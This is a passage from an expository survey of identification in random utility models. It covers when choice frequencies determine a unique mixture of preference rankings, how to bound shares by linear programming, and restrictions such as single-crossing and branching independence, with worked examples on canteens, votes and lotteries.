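With four options, the test also implies that a unique mixture can contain at most 12 of the 24 rankings. There are six ways to choose the top two options, and each allows four rankings. Those four form two separable pairs, and a unique mixture can include at most one ranking from each pair. An analyst who can rule out some rankings in advance can allow more than 12, but Chambers and Turansick show in *The limits of identification in discrete choice* that the data won't always determine the shares if more than 18 are permitted.

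### Knowing the types without knowing their shares

Turansick's third theorem shows that complete choice frequencies determine the support, the full set of rankings present in the population, only if they also determine each ranking's share. The proof uses the two mixtures built for the first theorem. One gives a particular ranking a positive share and the other gives it none, so their supports differ.

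Some entries on the list may still be certain. In the 40–30–30 example, every mixture that fits includes abcd. But the analyst can't tell whether anybody holds badc, abdc or bacd, so the number of types is also unknown. Anyone who wants to name the rankings in a fitted mixture, with labels such as "salad lovers" or "bargain hunters", needs to check uniqueness first, even if the exact percentages don't matter.

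### Looking at four options at a time

When a mixture of rankings of many options isn't unique, it also isn't unique for some set of four of those options. The two rankings in a separable pair put at least two of the top options in opposite orders, and at least two of the bottom options. Restricted to two such options from the top and two from the bottom, the rankings form one of the two pairs from Fishburn's example. So if the mixture is unique for every set of four options, it is unique overall. With ten options, there are 210 such sets.

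The converse is false, because a fifth option can resolve an ambiguity among the other four. Suppose half the diners have the ranking eabcd and half have badce. Without e, the rankings are abcd and badc, and the mixture isn't unique. With e, the two rankings never have the same set of options on top until all five are included, so they aren't a separable pair. Adding e helps because the diners who prefer a to b take e from the menu of c, d and e. Only the other diners choose between the salads c and d, and they all take d, so the canteen can see their salad preferences separately.

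### Luce and logit models

McClellon's result applies to the most widely used models of choice, the Luce and logit models. In the Luce model, each option has a positive weight, and its chance of being chosen from a menu is its weight divided by the total weight on the menu. For pairs, this is the Bradley–Terry model, with the weight equal to the exponential of the score. The logit model produces the same frequencies by adding a random term to each option's utility. Because the random terms can be arbitrarily large, every ranking has some chance of occurring. Turansick points out that more than one mixture of rankings can therefore produce any given Luce or logit frequencies for four or more options.

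The case of four options with equal weights shows how different these mixtures can be. Each option is then equally likely to be chosen from any menu that contains it. In the logit model, all 24 rankings have the same share, 1/24. But the frequencies would be exactly the same if only these 12 rankings existed, with a share of 1/12 each:

abcd, badc, acdb, cabd, adbc, dacb, bcad, cbda, bdca, dbac, cdab, dcba

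The choice frequencies would also be the same if people held only the other 12 rankings. The 12 listed rankings form six separable pairs, one for each possible set of top two options, and swapping the lower halves within each pair produces the other 12. So two populations can have no ranking in common and yet both appear to choose at random from every menu.

Caradonna and Turansick (2026), in *Identification in Stochastic Choice*, show that an analyst can read the weights directly from the data, because the ratio of two options' frequencies on the full menu is the ratio of their weights. An analyst who fits a logit model therefore gets one set of weights and, through the formula, one mixture of rankings. That mixture is unique only because the analyst assumed the formula. Other mixtures produce the same frequencies, so a perfect fit is no evidence for this one over the others.

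Turansick also turns McClellon's result into a check on the data. With four or more options, the mixture can be unique only if some Block–Marschak numbers are exactly zero, because every path is supported when they are all positive.

### Carrying out the check

An analyst with frequencies from every menu can proceed as follows:

1. Find one mixture that fits. It doesn't matter which, because if one mixture that fits contains a separable pair, they all do.
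2. Compare every two rankings in its support. For each k from 2 to n − 2, see whether the top k options are the same, and if so, whether the two rankings order both the top and the rest differently.
3. If there is no separable pair, report the shares as the only ones consistent with the frequencies and with random utility.
4. If there is one, exchange the lower parts of the two rankings for as many people as possible, and report the resulting mixture beside the original.

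A computer can make these comparisons easily. With ten options, a mixture built from the flow diagram has at most 5,120 rankings, or about 13 million pairs. Finding the first mixture can take longer when the data are a sample. To reduce the computation, *An alternative approach for nonparametric analysis of random utility models* (Turansick, 2025) proposes an equivalent of Kitamura and Stoye's test that works directly with the equations and inequalities the frequencies must satisfy.

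Sampling error also makes a pass less convincing. When the estimated frequencies fit no mixture, analysts usually replace them with the closest frequencies that do. These lie on the boundary of what random utility allows, where at least one Block–Marschak number is zero. The adjustment can therefore remove rankings that a few people hold, and a mixture may pass the test only because those rankings were removed.

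A more serious mistake is to apply the test to a mixture fitted only to choices from pairs, because the theorems assume frequencies from every menu. A separable pair still proves that other mixtures fit, since removing menus can only add to the mixtures that fit. But finding no separable pair doesn't show that the mixture is the only one that fits. With three options there are never any separable pairs, yet many mixtures can fit the same pairwise frequencies. So if a mixture fitted to pairwise comparisons of AI responses passes the test, that is no reason to think the fitted types are the real ones.

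Failing the check may be harmless. Suppose the fitted mixture is 60% abcd, 39.9% bacd and 0.1% badc. The rankings abcd and badc are a separable pair, so the mixture isn't unique. But only 0.1% of people hold badc, so the analyst can swap the lower halves of the two rankings for at most 0.1% of people on each side, and no share can move by more than 0.1 percentage points. In Fishburn's example, the same swap can change everyone's ranking.

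## Finding what the data settle and bounding the rest

An analyst whose mixture fails the uniqueness check can still answer many questions about the population. In the canteen with two hot dishes, a and b, and two salads, c and d, a population of 40% abcd, 30% abdc and 30% bacd produces the same choice frequencies as one of 70% abcd and 30% badc. In both, 70% of diners rank a first, 30% rank it second, and 30% rank c last. If the canteen needs only these numbers, it doesn't have to choose between the two populations.

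The agreement follows from Falmagne's theorem. Every mixture that fits the data has the same Block–Marschak numbers, so anything computed from those numbers is also identified.

### Where each option ranks

As before, q(x, A) is the share who rank everything outside menu A above x, and x above the rest of A. Suppose there are n options and a person ranks x in position k. That person puts k − 1 options above x, so x and the options below it form a menu of n − k + 1 options. Among the Block–Marschak numbers for x, the person counts only towards the one for that menu. Adding up the numbers for all menus of that size therefore counts everyone who ranks x in position k:

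share ranking x in position k = Σ q(x, A), over the menus A that contain x and have n − k + 1 options

With four options, for example, the share who rank c third is q(c, {a,c}) + q(c, {b,c}) + q(c, {c,d}). In the canteen, the first two terms are zero because nobody ranks a salad above a hot dish. The third term is 0.70.

Falmagne also proved this result. Sher, Fox and colleagues (2011), in *Partial Identification of Heterogeneity in Preference Orderings Over Discrete Choices*, recommend it for applied work, where analysts often want to know how popular an option is as a second or third choice.

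### Which election results are identified

If people vote according to their rankings, position shares are enough to determine the result of any positional voting rule. Such a rule awards a fixed number of points for each position and adds them up. Plurality gives one point for first place and nothing for the rest. The Borda rule gives n − 1 points for first place, n − 2 for second, and so on down to zero. Dividing an option's average points by n − 1 gives its Borda score, the chance that a random person prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative.

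Complete menu data also determine the winner under instant-runoff voting, even though the rule isn't positional. The rule eliminates the option with the fewest first choices, moves each of that option's supporters to their favourite among the remaining options, and repeats until one option is left. The vote shares in each round are the choice frequencies from the menu of remaining options.

Two other methods use only comparisons between pairs. The first picks the Condorcet winner, the option that beats every other option in a majority vote between the two. Some populations have none, such as the earlier one whose majorities formed a cycle. The second, the Kemeny rule, ranks all the options. It scores each possible ranking by adding up, over all pairs, the share of people who agree with the ranking about that pair, and it picks the ranking with the highest total.

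| Rule | What decides the result | Data from all menus | Data from pairs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | choices from the full menu | identified | open |
| Instant-runoff | choices from the full menu and from the surviving options | identified | open |
| Borda | the average share that prefers the option to each alternative | identified | identified |
| Other positional rules | the share at each position | identified | open |
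| Condorcet | majorities in pairs | identified | identified |
| Kemeny | shares in pairs | identified | identified |

"Open" means that the data can leave the result undecided, though sometimes they settle it. For example, if 90% of people prefer x to y and 90% prefer x to z, at least 80% must have x as their favourite of the three, so x wins under plurality whatever the mixture.

### An election that pairs cannot settle

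Suppose a canteen with three dishes knows only that 45% of diners prefer a to b, 60% prefer a to c, and 60% prefer b to c. Both of these populations fit:

| | First population | Second population |
|---|---|---|
| Rankings | 45% abc, 40% cba, 15% bac | 55% bac, 40% cab, 5% abc |
| First choices for a, b, c | 45%, 15%, 40% | 5%, 55%, 40% |
| Plurality winner | a | b |
| Instant-runoff winner | a | b |
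| Borda winner | b | b |
| Condorcet winner | b | b |
| Kemeny ranking | bac | bac |

In the first population, b beats each of the other dishes in a head-to-head vote, but few diners like it best, so instant-runoff voting eliminates it first. In the second, most diners like b best.

These populations are the two extremes. Since 55% of diners prefer b to a and 60% prefer b to c, between 15% and 55% must prefer b to both, making it their favourite.

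Pairwise data still determine the Borda result because they fix the average number of options that people rank below b. In the first population, 15% rank b above two dishes and 85% rank it above one, an average of 1.15. In the second, 55% rank it above two, 5% above one and 40% above none, which also averages 1.15. Pairwise data don't fix the spread around this average, so Borda is the only positional rule whose result they always determine. The Borda rule is also closely tied to what a reward model learns from pooled comparisons. A developer who has such comparisons for every pair of responses can tell which response wins the most pairwise votes, but may be unable to tell which is the most common favourite.

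### Who gains from a change of menu

Sher and colleagues study theoretically an analyst who sees the same population choose from many menus but can't follow individual people and has no list of characteristics that explains why people like one option more than another. In one of their examples, television, the programmes on offer change between time slots, and it is hard to say which measurable characteristics separate *Seinfeld* from *Friends*. The paper contains no estimates from real data. Its only numerical results are counts, such as 5,040 rankings against 441 choice frequencies (not all of them independent) when there are seven programmes.

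Its main positive result is that such an analyst can find the exact share of people who would be better off with one menu than with another by looking at choices from the two menus combined. People who pick something found on only one menu prefer that menu, and people who pick something found on both are indifferent.

For instance, suppose the canteen serving the earlier population of 40% abc, 35% bca and 25% cab replaces a menu of a and c with one of b and c. The choice frequencies when all three are on the menu show that 40% of diners lose from the change, 35% gain, and the 25% who eat c either way don't mind.

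The same approach works for three menus, A, B and C. To find the share of people who prefer A to B and B to C, the analyst takes those who pick something that is on B but not on C when B and C are combined, then subtracts those who still do so after A's options are added. The remaining people would rather have A. The same calculation gave the share of abc people in the original three-option example, with single options instead of menus.

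It fails with four menus. If each menu contains one option, the analyst would need the share of every ranking of four options, which choice frequencies generally can't supply. Sher and colleagues conjecture that observing choices from menus with further options would not solve the problem. This must be right as a general claim, because everyone might rank the further options last, and then the larger menus would add no information. But an additional option can help in particular populations, as the dish e did for the diners with rankings eabcd and badce.

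### Two preferences in the same person

With data from every menu, an analyst can work out what share of people hold each ranking of any three options, because the mixture of rankings is always unique for three. For example, the data identify the share who prefer a to b and b to c. They may not identify shares defined by two comparisons that involve four different options, such as the share who prefer a to b and c to d.

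Caradonna and Turansick prove that if two mixtures give the same frequencies on every menu, some finite sequence of swaps turns one into the other. A swap exchanges the lower parts of a separable pair of rankings, producing two other rankings. Complete menu data therefore settle a share or an average for every population exactly when no swap can change it.

Position shares pass the test. If x is in the upper part of the two rankings, the swap leaves its positions unchanged, and if x is in the lower part, the two people trade the positions they give it. The share of people who prefer both a to b and c to d fails the test. The swap turns the rankings abcd and badc into abdc and bacd, and of these four only abcd has both preferences.

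Getting from one mixture to another can take several swaps. Caradonna and Turansick give an example in which a population divided equally among abcdef, baefcd and cdbafe produces the same frequencies as one divided equally among abefcd, bacdfe and cdbaef. The first swap turns abcdef and baefcd into abefcd and bacdef. The ranking bacdef belongs to neither population, but it has the same top four options as cdbafe, and a second swap turns those two into bacdfe and cdbaef. An analyst who stops after one swap may therefore miss some of the mixtures that fit.

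### The whole range in Fishburn's example

In Fishburn's example, half the diners prefer a to b, half prefer c to d, and everyone prefers the hot dishes a and b to the salads c and d. Only four rankings are possible. If t is the share with the ranking abcd, the other shares follow:

| Ranking | Share |
|---|---|
| abcd | t |
| abdc | ½ − t |
| bacd | ½ − t |
| badc | t |

Half the diners prefer a to b, so the shares of abcd and abdc must add up to ½. Half prefer c to d, so the shares of abcd and bacd must also add up to ½. The last share is whatever remains. Since no share can be negative, t can be anything from 0 to ½, and Fishburn's two mixtures are the ends of this range.

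The share who prefer a to b and also c to d is t, which could be anywhere from zero to one half even when all the choice frequencies are known. The two set meals would give a share 2t of diners both their favourites, which could be anywhere from none of them to all of them. Asking the same diners both questions would determine t.

If a share p of people prefer a to b and a share s prefer c to d, the share who hold both preferences is at least p + s − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) and at most the smaller of p and s. These bounds are closer together when the splits are less even. Molinari (2020), in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, traces bounds of this type to work in probability theory by Hoeffding in 1940 and Fréchet in 1951.

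Caradonna and Turansick apply the idea to an imaginary vote on transport policy, in which a is high-speed rail, b is local buses and subways, c is a congestion charge and d is bike lanes. Everyone prefers both transit projects to the other two policies. Suburban commuters rank the policies a, b, d, c, from best to worst. Polls on various subsets of the policies show that five eighths of voters prefer a to b and five eighths prefer d to c. Suburban commuters could then make up between a quarter and five eighths of the population. A politician considering a new policy for their benefit would not know whether they were a minority or a majority.

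### Bounds from linear programming

When there are more rankings to consider, an analyst can find the range with a linear programme, a standard method for maximising or minimising a sum subject to linear equations and inequalities. Write m(r) for the share of people with ranking r. In Fishburn's example, the programme for the share who prefer a to b and c to d is:

```
maximise, then minimise    m(abcd)

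subject to    m(abcd) + m(abdc) = 1/2    (a over b)
              m(bacd) + m(badc) = 1/2    (b over a)
              m(abcd) + m(bacd) = 1/2    (c over d)
              m(abdc) + m(badc) = 1/2    (d over c)
              every share at least 0
```

The maximum is one half and the minimum is zero. The general version, which Sher and colleagues set out, is:

```
maximise, then minimise    the sum of w(r) × m(r) over all rankings r

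subject to    for each observed menu A and each option x in A,
              the shares of the rankings that pick x from A add up to P(x, A)

              every share at least 0
```

The weight w(r) is 1 for rankings in the group of interest and 0 for the others. For an average, such as the average benefit from a policy, w(r) can be any number attached to the ranking. The programme requires no assumption beyond random utility, and the bounds are as tight as the data allow. Every value between the bounds is also possible, because any weighted average of two mixtures that fit the data also fits.

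Menus without data contribute no equations. Sher and colleagues credit the economist Charles Manski with using this approach earlier to bound how often people would choose an option from an unobserved menu. The range of 15% to 55% for first choices of b is a bound of this kind.

The linear programme can give a much narrower range than the simple bound because it uses all the menus at once. Suppose each of four options is equally likely to be chosen from any menu. Half of the population prefers a to b and half prefers c to d, so the simple bound on the share with both preferences is again zero to one half. But the frequencies also imply that one sixth of people have a and c as their top two. These people prefer a to b and c to d, so the share is at least one sixth. Another sixth have a and d as their top two. They belong to the half who prefer a to b, but they prefer d to c, so the share is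 at most one third. The programme confirms that both limits are attainable. An analyst who fitted a logit model would report exactly one quarter, and the output wouldn't show that the precision came from the formula.

Molinari describes how analysts in partial identification avoid this. They first report the range of answers that the data allow with as few assumptions as possible. They then add assumptions one at a time and report how far each narrows the range. Readers can see which part of the answer comes from the data, and can stop at the last assumption they find believable.

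If the frequencies estimated from a sample fit no mixture, the linear programme has no solution. The analyst can again use the closest frequencies that do fit, but both ends of the range are then estimates with sampling errors.

### Keeping the programme small enough to solve

The general programme has one unknown for every ranking. That means 3.6 million unknowns for ten options and 1.3 trillion for fifteen.

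Caradonna and Turansick suggest starting from one mixture that fits the data and treating the sizes of the swaps as the unknowns. Fishburn's example then has only one unknown, t. They expect this approach to greatly reduce the number of unknowns in general, but the reduction depends on how many rankings the data rule out. If every ranking of ten options is held by someone, subtracting the number of independent frequencies from the number of free shares leaves 3,624,702 independent directions of change, only about 0.1% fewer than the free shares.

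The flow diagram reduces the number of unknowns more reliably. For a quantity that depends only on Block–Marschak numbers, such as b's share of first choices when the data cover only pairs, the unknowns can be the amounts on the diagram's lines, of which there are 5,120 for ten options.

Joint preferences take a little more work, since the diagram doesn't show who took which path. To bound the share of people who prefer both a to b and c to d, an analyst can divide the population into four groups, one for each combination of preferences over the two pairs, and give each group its own diagram. People who prefer a to b remove a before b, so their paths never visit a menu that contains a but not b. Chang and colleagues describe how to restrict a diagram to paths that rank one option above another. The four flows must add up to q(x, A) on every line, and the programme maximises or minimises the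 size of one group. This takes just under 10,000 unknowns for ten options and about half a million for fifteen. The number still roughly doubles with each added option, so the method can handle a few dozen options at most.

### Finding the extreme mixtures

Each linear programme gives only one bound. To describe the whole identified set, an analyst could list its corners, the fitting mixtures that are not averages of two other fitting mixtures. Every fitting mixture is a weighted average of corners, and every linear programme has a best solution at a corner, so a full list would give the bounds on every share. Corners also tend to be the simplest explanations of the data. With ten options, a corner includes at most 4,098 of the 3.6 million possible rankings.

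Turansick proposes finding corners by building mixtures path by path from the flow diagram, as before, but taking the rankings in a fixed order. The first ranking gets the largest share its path allows, and each later ranking gets as much as possible of what remains. The analyst repeats this for every possible order.

In the canteen with the 40–30–30 mixture, an order that starts with abcd gives it 70% and leaves 30% for badc. An order that starts with abdc gives it 30%, and the rest of the population must then be 40% abcd and 30% bacd. These two mixtures are the only corners, and every other mixture that fits the data lies on the line between them. Trying every order is impractical even here, since 24 rankings have about 6 × 10²³ orders, although most of them lead to a corner the analyst has already found.

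Each mixture that the method produces is a corner, but Turansick left open whether the method finds every corner. Caradonna and Turansick later proved that it doesn't. The first ranking to receive a positive share always empties at least one line, so no other ranking in the finished mixture can use that line. The method therefore can't produce a corner in which every line belongs to at least two rankings, whatever the order.

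Such corners exist. Chambers and Turansick (2025) had already constructed eight rankings, each of which shares every line of its path with at least one of the others. An even split among the eight is a corner because no other mixture of them gives the same frequencies. A range based only on the corners that Turansick's method finds may therefore be too narrow. The linear programme avoids this problem because it covers every fitting mixture without listing them.

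## Restricting which rankings can occur together

When the bounds are too wide to be useful, an analyst can narrow them by assuming that some rankings do not occur together in the population. In Fishburn's example, the share of diners who prefer a to b and also c to d could be anything from zero to one half, and such an assumption can reduce that range to a single number. That number depends on the assumption, so it matters whether there are outside reasons to believe the assumption and whether the choice frequencies could have shown it to be false.

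### Options and people in order

Voters, like political parties, may line up from left to right. If one voter prefers the Centre party to the Left party, every voter further to the right probably does too. *Single-Crossing Random Utility Models* (Apesteguia, Ballester and Lu, 2017) turns this idea into a restriction on mixtures of rankings. The analyst first orders the options. A mixture is single-crossing if its rankings can be lined up so that, for every two options, preferences switch at most once along the line, from the option earlier in the order to the later one.

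This makes the mixture unique. Give each voter a position between 0 and 1, with the leftmost at 0. If 30% of voters prefer Left to Centre, they must be the voters at positions below 0.30. The frequency for every other pair marks a switching point in the same way, and the switching points together give the ranking at each position. Suppose 30% prefer Left (L) to Centre (C), 50% prefer Left to Right (R), and 60% prefer Centre to Right:

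| Position | L or C | L or R | C or R | Ranking | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.30 | L | L | C | LCR | 30% |
| 0.30 to 0.50 | C | L | C | CLR | 20% |
| 0.50 to 0.60 | C | R | C | CRL | 10% |
| 0.60 to 1 | C | R | R | RCL | 40% |

The analyst needs only choices from pairs. These three frequencies alone would allow anything from 30% to 60% of voters to have Centre as their favourite, but the assumption narrows that range to 30%.

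In return, the analyst has to assume that every voter's ranking fits the ordering. If anybody ranks Centre first, nobody can rank it last, so the population can't include protest voters who prefer both extremes to the middle. The analyst can check one consequence of this. If Centre has some first-choice support and Right withdraws, all of Right's voters should move to Centre. Apesteguia and colleagues call this condition Centrality. They show that choice data are single-crossing exactly when they satisfy Centrality and no remaining option's share falls when the menu shrinks.

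Pairwise data also provide a check. The share of voters who prefer Left to Right must lie between the shares for the two neighbouring pairs, here 30% and 60%. If that share were 70%, the voters between 0.60 and 0.70 would prefer Left to Right, Right to Centre and Centre to Left, which no ranking allows.

The Bradley–Terry model often fails this check. If the scores of three responses rise or fall along the order, the gap between the first and last is larger than the gap between either of them and the middle one, so the choice frequency for the first and last lies outside the permitted range. Any sequence of five different scores contains three that rise or fall along it. Bradley–Terry frequencies for five or more responses with different scores therefore can't come from a single-crossing mixture, whatever order the analyst chooses.

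### Which order?

In Fishburn's example, half the diners prefer a to b and half prefer c to d. If the analyst orders the dishes a, b, c, d, the half of the line that prefers a to b also prefers c to d, so the population is half abcd and half badc. If the analyst orders them a, b, d, c, that half prefers d to c instead, and the population is half abdc and half bacd. Both mixtures fit the choice frequencies perfectly, so only the assumed order determines which one the analyst recovers.

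More generally, suppose a share p of people prefer a to b and a share s prefer c to d. If a comes before b in the order and c comes before d, both groups start at the left end of the line and overlap as much as possible. If d comes before c, the groups start at opposite ends and overlap as little as possible. A single-crossing mixture therefore always puts the overlap at one end of the simple range from the previous section, rather than at a cautious value in between.

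In the example of the vote on transport policy, Caradonna and Turansick order the policies by fiscal cost, with high-speed rail first, then local transit, bike lanes and the congestion charge. Under this order, suburban commuters make up five eighths of voters. An order that put the congestion charge before the bike lanes would fit the same polls, but suburban commuters would then be only a quarter of voters. These are the highest and lowest shares that the polls allow, so the politician's conclusion about whether the commuters are a majority would depend on which of these two policies the politician put first.

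### Restrictions that always leave one mixture

Some data, such as the earlier case of four options equally popular on every menu, fit random utility but no single-crossing mixture. Every pair splits 50–50, so with the order a, b, c, d, a single-crossing population would have to be half abcd and half dcba. Nobody in that population would pick b or c from the full menu, but half the people in the data do. Any other order fails in the same way.

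Caradonna and Turansick propose a weaker condition, swap-progressivity, that avoids this problem. The analyst again chooses an order of the options and lines people up, then sends them through the flow diagram. At the full menu, the people at the left end of the line leave by the first option in the order, the next people leave by the second, and so on. The Block–Marschak numbers give the share of people who leave by each option. People who reach the same later menu by different routes keep their places in line and again leave in order. For each order, every data set that fits random utility has exactly one swap-progressive mixture, which is the single-crossing mixture if one exists.

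Suleymanov (2024), in *Branching-independent random utility model*, uses independence instead of an order. A mixture is branching-independent if, among people who have the same k options on top, the order in which they rank those options is independent of the order in which they rank the rest, for every k and every such set of options. For example, among the diners who rank both hot dishes above both salads, those who prefer a to b would be exactly as likely as the others to prefer c to d.

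Every data set that fits random utility has exactly one branching-independent mixture, and the flow diagram shows why. The people who reach a menu have all ranked the same options above those in it, though perhaps in different orders. Under branching independence, their route to the menu doesn't affect where they go next. The chance of leaving menu A by removing x must therefore be q(x, A) divided by the total flow through A. Multiplying these chances along a path gives the share of people with the matching ranking. In the canteen where 70% prefer a to b and 70% prefer c to d, the shares are 49% abcd, 21% abdc, 21% bacd and 9% badc.

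The table compares the answers to one question, the share of people who prefer both a to b and c to d.

| Assumption | Fishburn's example | Four equally popular options |
|---|---|---|
| Random utility only | 0 to 1/2 | 1/6 to 1/3 |
| Single-crossing, order a, b, c, d | 1/2 | no mixture fits |
| Single-crossing, order a, b, d, c | 0 | no mixture fits |
| Swap-progressive, order a, b, c, d | 1/2 | 1/3 |
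| Swap-progressive, order a, b, d, c | 0 | 1/6 |
| Branching-independent | 1/4 | 1/4 |

### Evidence about people, or a convention?

*Frame-dependent Random Utility* adopts Suleymanov's approach for a model in which the way options are presented can make them more attractive. The approach is appealing because it makes the mixture unique while the model can still explain as much data as before. But choice frequencies can never be evidence for or against branching independence, because if any mixture fits them, a branching-independent one does too. The same is true of swap-progressivity.

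The case for independence therefore has to come from outside the data, and it is often weak because tastes tend to have common causes. A diner who prefers the lighter hot dish may well prefer the lighter salad, and a voter's views on one policy usually help predict their views on another.

It seems better to treat branching independence as a convention for picking one mixture to report. It doesn't require an order of the options, and the shares are easy to compute. The mixture it picks is also the most evenly spread of those that fit, as measured by entropy, so it adds no association between preferences beyond what the frequencies require. But it gives a positive share to every ranking that appears in any fitting mixture. In Fishburn's example it yields four types of diner, although two would be enough. An analyst who reports this mixture should also give the bounds.

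A single-crossing mixture that fits is slightly better evidence, because it could have failed to fit. But Fishburn's data fit under two orders that imply opposite populations, so a good fit doesn't show that the analyst chose the right order. The analyst has to justify the order from knowledge of the options. Such a justification is plausible for parties, insurance deductibles or levels of public spending, but much less so for a list of dishes or for AI responses that differ in accuracy, tone and length.

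### Ruling out rankings in advance

An analyst can also write down a list of permitted rankings and leave their shares free. In the canteen with 70% for a over b and 70% for c over d, only four rankings are possible to begin with. Ruling out any one of them leaves at most one mixture:

| Ruled out | abcd | abdc | bacd | badc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| badc | 40% | 30% | 30% | – |
| bacd | 70% | 0% | – | 30% |
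| abdc | 70% | – | 0% | 30% |
| abcd | – | no fit | no fit | no fit |

The frequencies contradict only the assumption that nobody holds abcd. If the diners are really 40% abcd, 30% abdc and 30% bacd, an analyst who rules out bacd will get a perfect fit and a unique answer, but that answer will assign 30% of diners a ranking that none of them holds.

A list is identifying if no two different mixtures of its rankings give the same frequencies on every menu. Chambers and Turansick prove that an identifying list for n options can contain at most (n − 2) × 2^(n−1) + 2 rankings, and that some lists reach this limit. The limit is one more than the number of independent frequencies, because a longer list would have more free shares than independent frequencies to determine them.

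| Options | All rankings | Longest identifying list | Fraction permitted | Most rankings in a single-crossing mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 24 | 18 | 75% | 7 |
| 5 | 120 | 50 | 42% | 11 |
| 7 | 5,040 | 322 | 6.4% | 22 |
| 9 | 362,880 | 1,794 | 0.49% | 37 |
| 10 | 3,628,800 | 4,098 | 0.11% | 46 |

Adding an nth option roughly doubles the length of the longest list but multiplies the number of rankings by n, so the permitted fraction quickly approaches zero. Chambers and Turansick conclude that restrictions of this kind must rule out almost all types of behaviour. Single-crossing is stricter still, allowing at most n(n − 1)/2 + 1 rankings in a mixture, because each step along the line has to switch at least one pair and no pair can switch twice.

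The limit does not apply to branching independence, which restricts the rankings' shares of the population rather than which rankings can occur. All 3,628,800 rankings of ten options are allowed, but the Block–Marschak numbers determine the share of each one.

### Checking a list

An analyst can check whether a list is identifying by trying to recover the shares one at a time. Suppose the list is abcd, abdc and badc. Only badc starts with b, so its share is the frequency of b on the full menu. Only abcd removes c from the menu {c,d}, so its share is q(c, {c,d}). Other rankings also use every line that abdc follows in the flow diagram, so the analyst finds its share by subtracting the other two shares from 1.

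Chambers and Turansick call a list edge decomposable if, in every subset of the list, at least one ranking uses a line that no other ranking in the subset uses. An analyst can easily build such a list by starting with any ranking and repeatedly adding one whose path uses a line that no ranking already in the list uses. The longest edge-decomposable lists are as long as any identifying list can be. The rankings in a single-crossing mixture always form an edge-decomposable list.

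The rankings abcd, bcda, cdab and dabc do too. Each starts one step later in the same cycle. Every option is first in exactly one ranking, so how often an option is chosen from the full menu equals the share of the population with that ranking. The earlier three-option population whose majorities formed a cycle had this structure. Chambers and Turansick also show that an analyst who knows only that the population has this structure can recover the cycle from the choices.

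Edge decomposability guarantees that a list is identifying, but some identifying lists lack it. In the list of eight rankings from the previous section, no ranking has a line to itself, but the analyst can still find the shares by solving several equations together. For example, three of the Block–Marschak numbers equal m₂ + m₄, m₂ + m₈ and m₄ + m₈, where m₂ is the share of the second ranking on the list. Adding the first two sums, subtracting the third and halving the result gives m₂.

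Caradonna and Turansick give a condition that covers every list. A list is not identifying exactly when an analyst can draw two different collections of rankings from it, with repeats allowed, and turn one into the other by repeatedly swapping the lower parts of rankings that have the same options on top. The rankings produced along the way don't have to be on the list. In the six-option example from the previous section, two swaps turned one population of three rankings into another. A list of those six rankings is therefore not identifying, even though any one swap among them that changes anything produces a ranking outside the list.

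### Choices between lotteries

Economists often have better reasons to rule out rankings when the options are lotteries. Caradonna and Turansick consider four:

- a: an even chance of $10 or $20
- b: an even chance of $5 or $25
- c: a 25% chance of $10 and a 75% chance of $20
- d: a 25% chance of $5 and a 75% chance of $25

Lottery c is an even chance of playing a or receiving $20, and d is an even chance of playing b or receiving $25. Anyone who prefers more money prefers c to a and d to b. If people also rank lotteries by expected utility, anyone who prefers b to a must prefer d to c. Only five of the 24 rankings meet these conditions: dcba, dcab, dbca, cdab and cadb.

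The list still contains a separable pair, dcba and cdab. Exchanging their lower parts gives dcab and cdba, but a person with the ranking cdba would prefer b to a and c to d, which violates expected utility. The five rankings form an identifying list.

With enough different lotteries, the analyst can recover everyone's utilities as well as their rankings. Suppose the prizes are $0, $40, $70 and $100. Utilities have no natural zero or unit, so we can set the utility of $0 to 0 and that of $100 to 1. Two numbers, u for $40 and v for $70, then describe a person completely. To find the distribution of u, the analyst can ask people to choose between $40 for certain and a chance t of winning $100. A person takes the $40 if u is greater than t, so repeating the question for many values of t shows how u varies across the population. The same method works for v.

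These questions alone would leave the problem from Fishburn's example, because they don't show which values of u and v belong to the same person. Consider two populations, each with two equal groups:

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Population 1 | u = 0.5, v = 0.8 | u = 0.6, v = 0.9 |
| Population 2 | u = 0.5, v = 0.9 | u = 0.6, v = 0.8 |

Questions about $40 for certain or $70 for certain give the same results in both populations. But an even chance of $40 or $70 is worth 0.65 to one group in population 1 and 0.75 to the other, while everyone in population 2 values it at 0.70. If the alternative is a 72% chance of $100, half of population 1 and all of population 2 choose the 72% chance.

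Lin gives a short proof that this approach always works for expected utility, Gul and Pesendorfer's result, when the prizes are money:

1. Fix a lottery p that gives every prize some chance.
2. Make a second lottery by raising the chance of $40 by r₁ and the chance of $70 by r₂, lowering the chance of $100 by t, and adjusting the chance of $0 so that the total is still one. Any of these changes can be negative. If they are too large, shrink them all in proportion, which doesn't affect anyone's preference.
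3. The new lottery's expected utility differs from that of p by r₁u + r₂v − t. A person therefore prefers p exactly when r₁u + r₂v is less than t.
4. The share of people who choose p is the share for whom r₁u + r₂v is less than t. Varying t gives the full distribution of r₁u + r₂v, and varying r₁ and r₂ gives the distribution of every weighted sum of u and v.
5. By the Cramér–Wold theorem, the distributions of all the weighted sums determine the joint distribution of u and v.

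The theorem works a little like a medical scanner, which reconstructs a cross-section of the body from X-rays taken at many angles. Each weighted sum is a view of the population from one angle. The proof uses only choices between pairs that all include the same lottery p. But it needs frequencies for every angle, so a real survey can only approximate the distribution.

### When people depart from expected utility

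Many people violate expected utility in well-known experiments such as the Allais paradox, so Lin examines three theories that relax it.

The mixture stays unique under disappointment aversion, Faruk Gul's 1991 theory. Each person has utilities for the prizes and a number β. The value of a lottery is the level at which the average shortfall below it equals the average excess above it divided by 1 + β. Suppose a lottery gives an even chance of $0 or $100, with utilities 0 and 1. A person with β = 0 values it at 0.5, as in expected utility, while a person with β = 1 values it at one third, because a win counts half as much as a loss of the same size. Lin's proof uses lotteries that rank between the two best prizes. Winning the best prize is then the only pleasant surprise, so β affects trade-offs that involve that prize but not trade-offs among the others. Varying the odds lets the analyst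 recover the joint distribution of β and the utilities.

Choice frequencies need not determine a unique mixture of preferences when people have betweenness preferences, a broader class in which a person who is indifferent between two lotteries is also indifferent between them and any mixture of the two. In Lin's three-prize counterexample, a version of Fishburn's, two people agree on which lotteries are as good as the middle prize but rank both the better lotteries and the worse lotteries differently. Swapping their rankings of the worse lotteries gives two new people who also have betweenness preferences. A population split evenly between the original two has the same choice frequencies on every menu as a population split evenly between the new two.

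Weighted utility lies between expected utility and betweenness. Each prize has a weight as well as a utility, and the value of a lottery is

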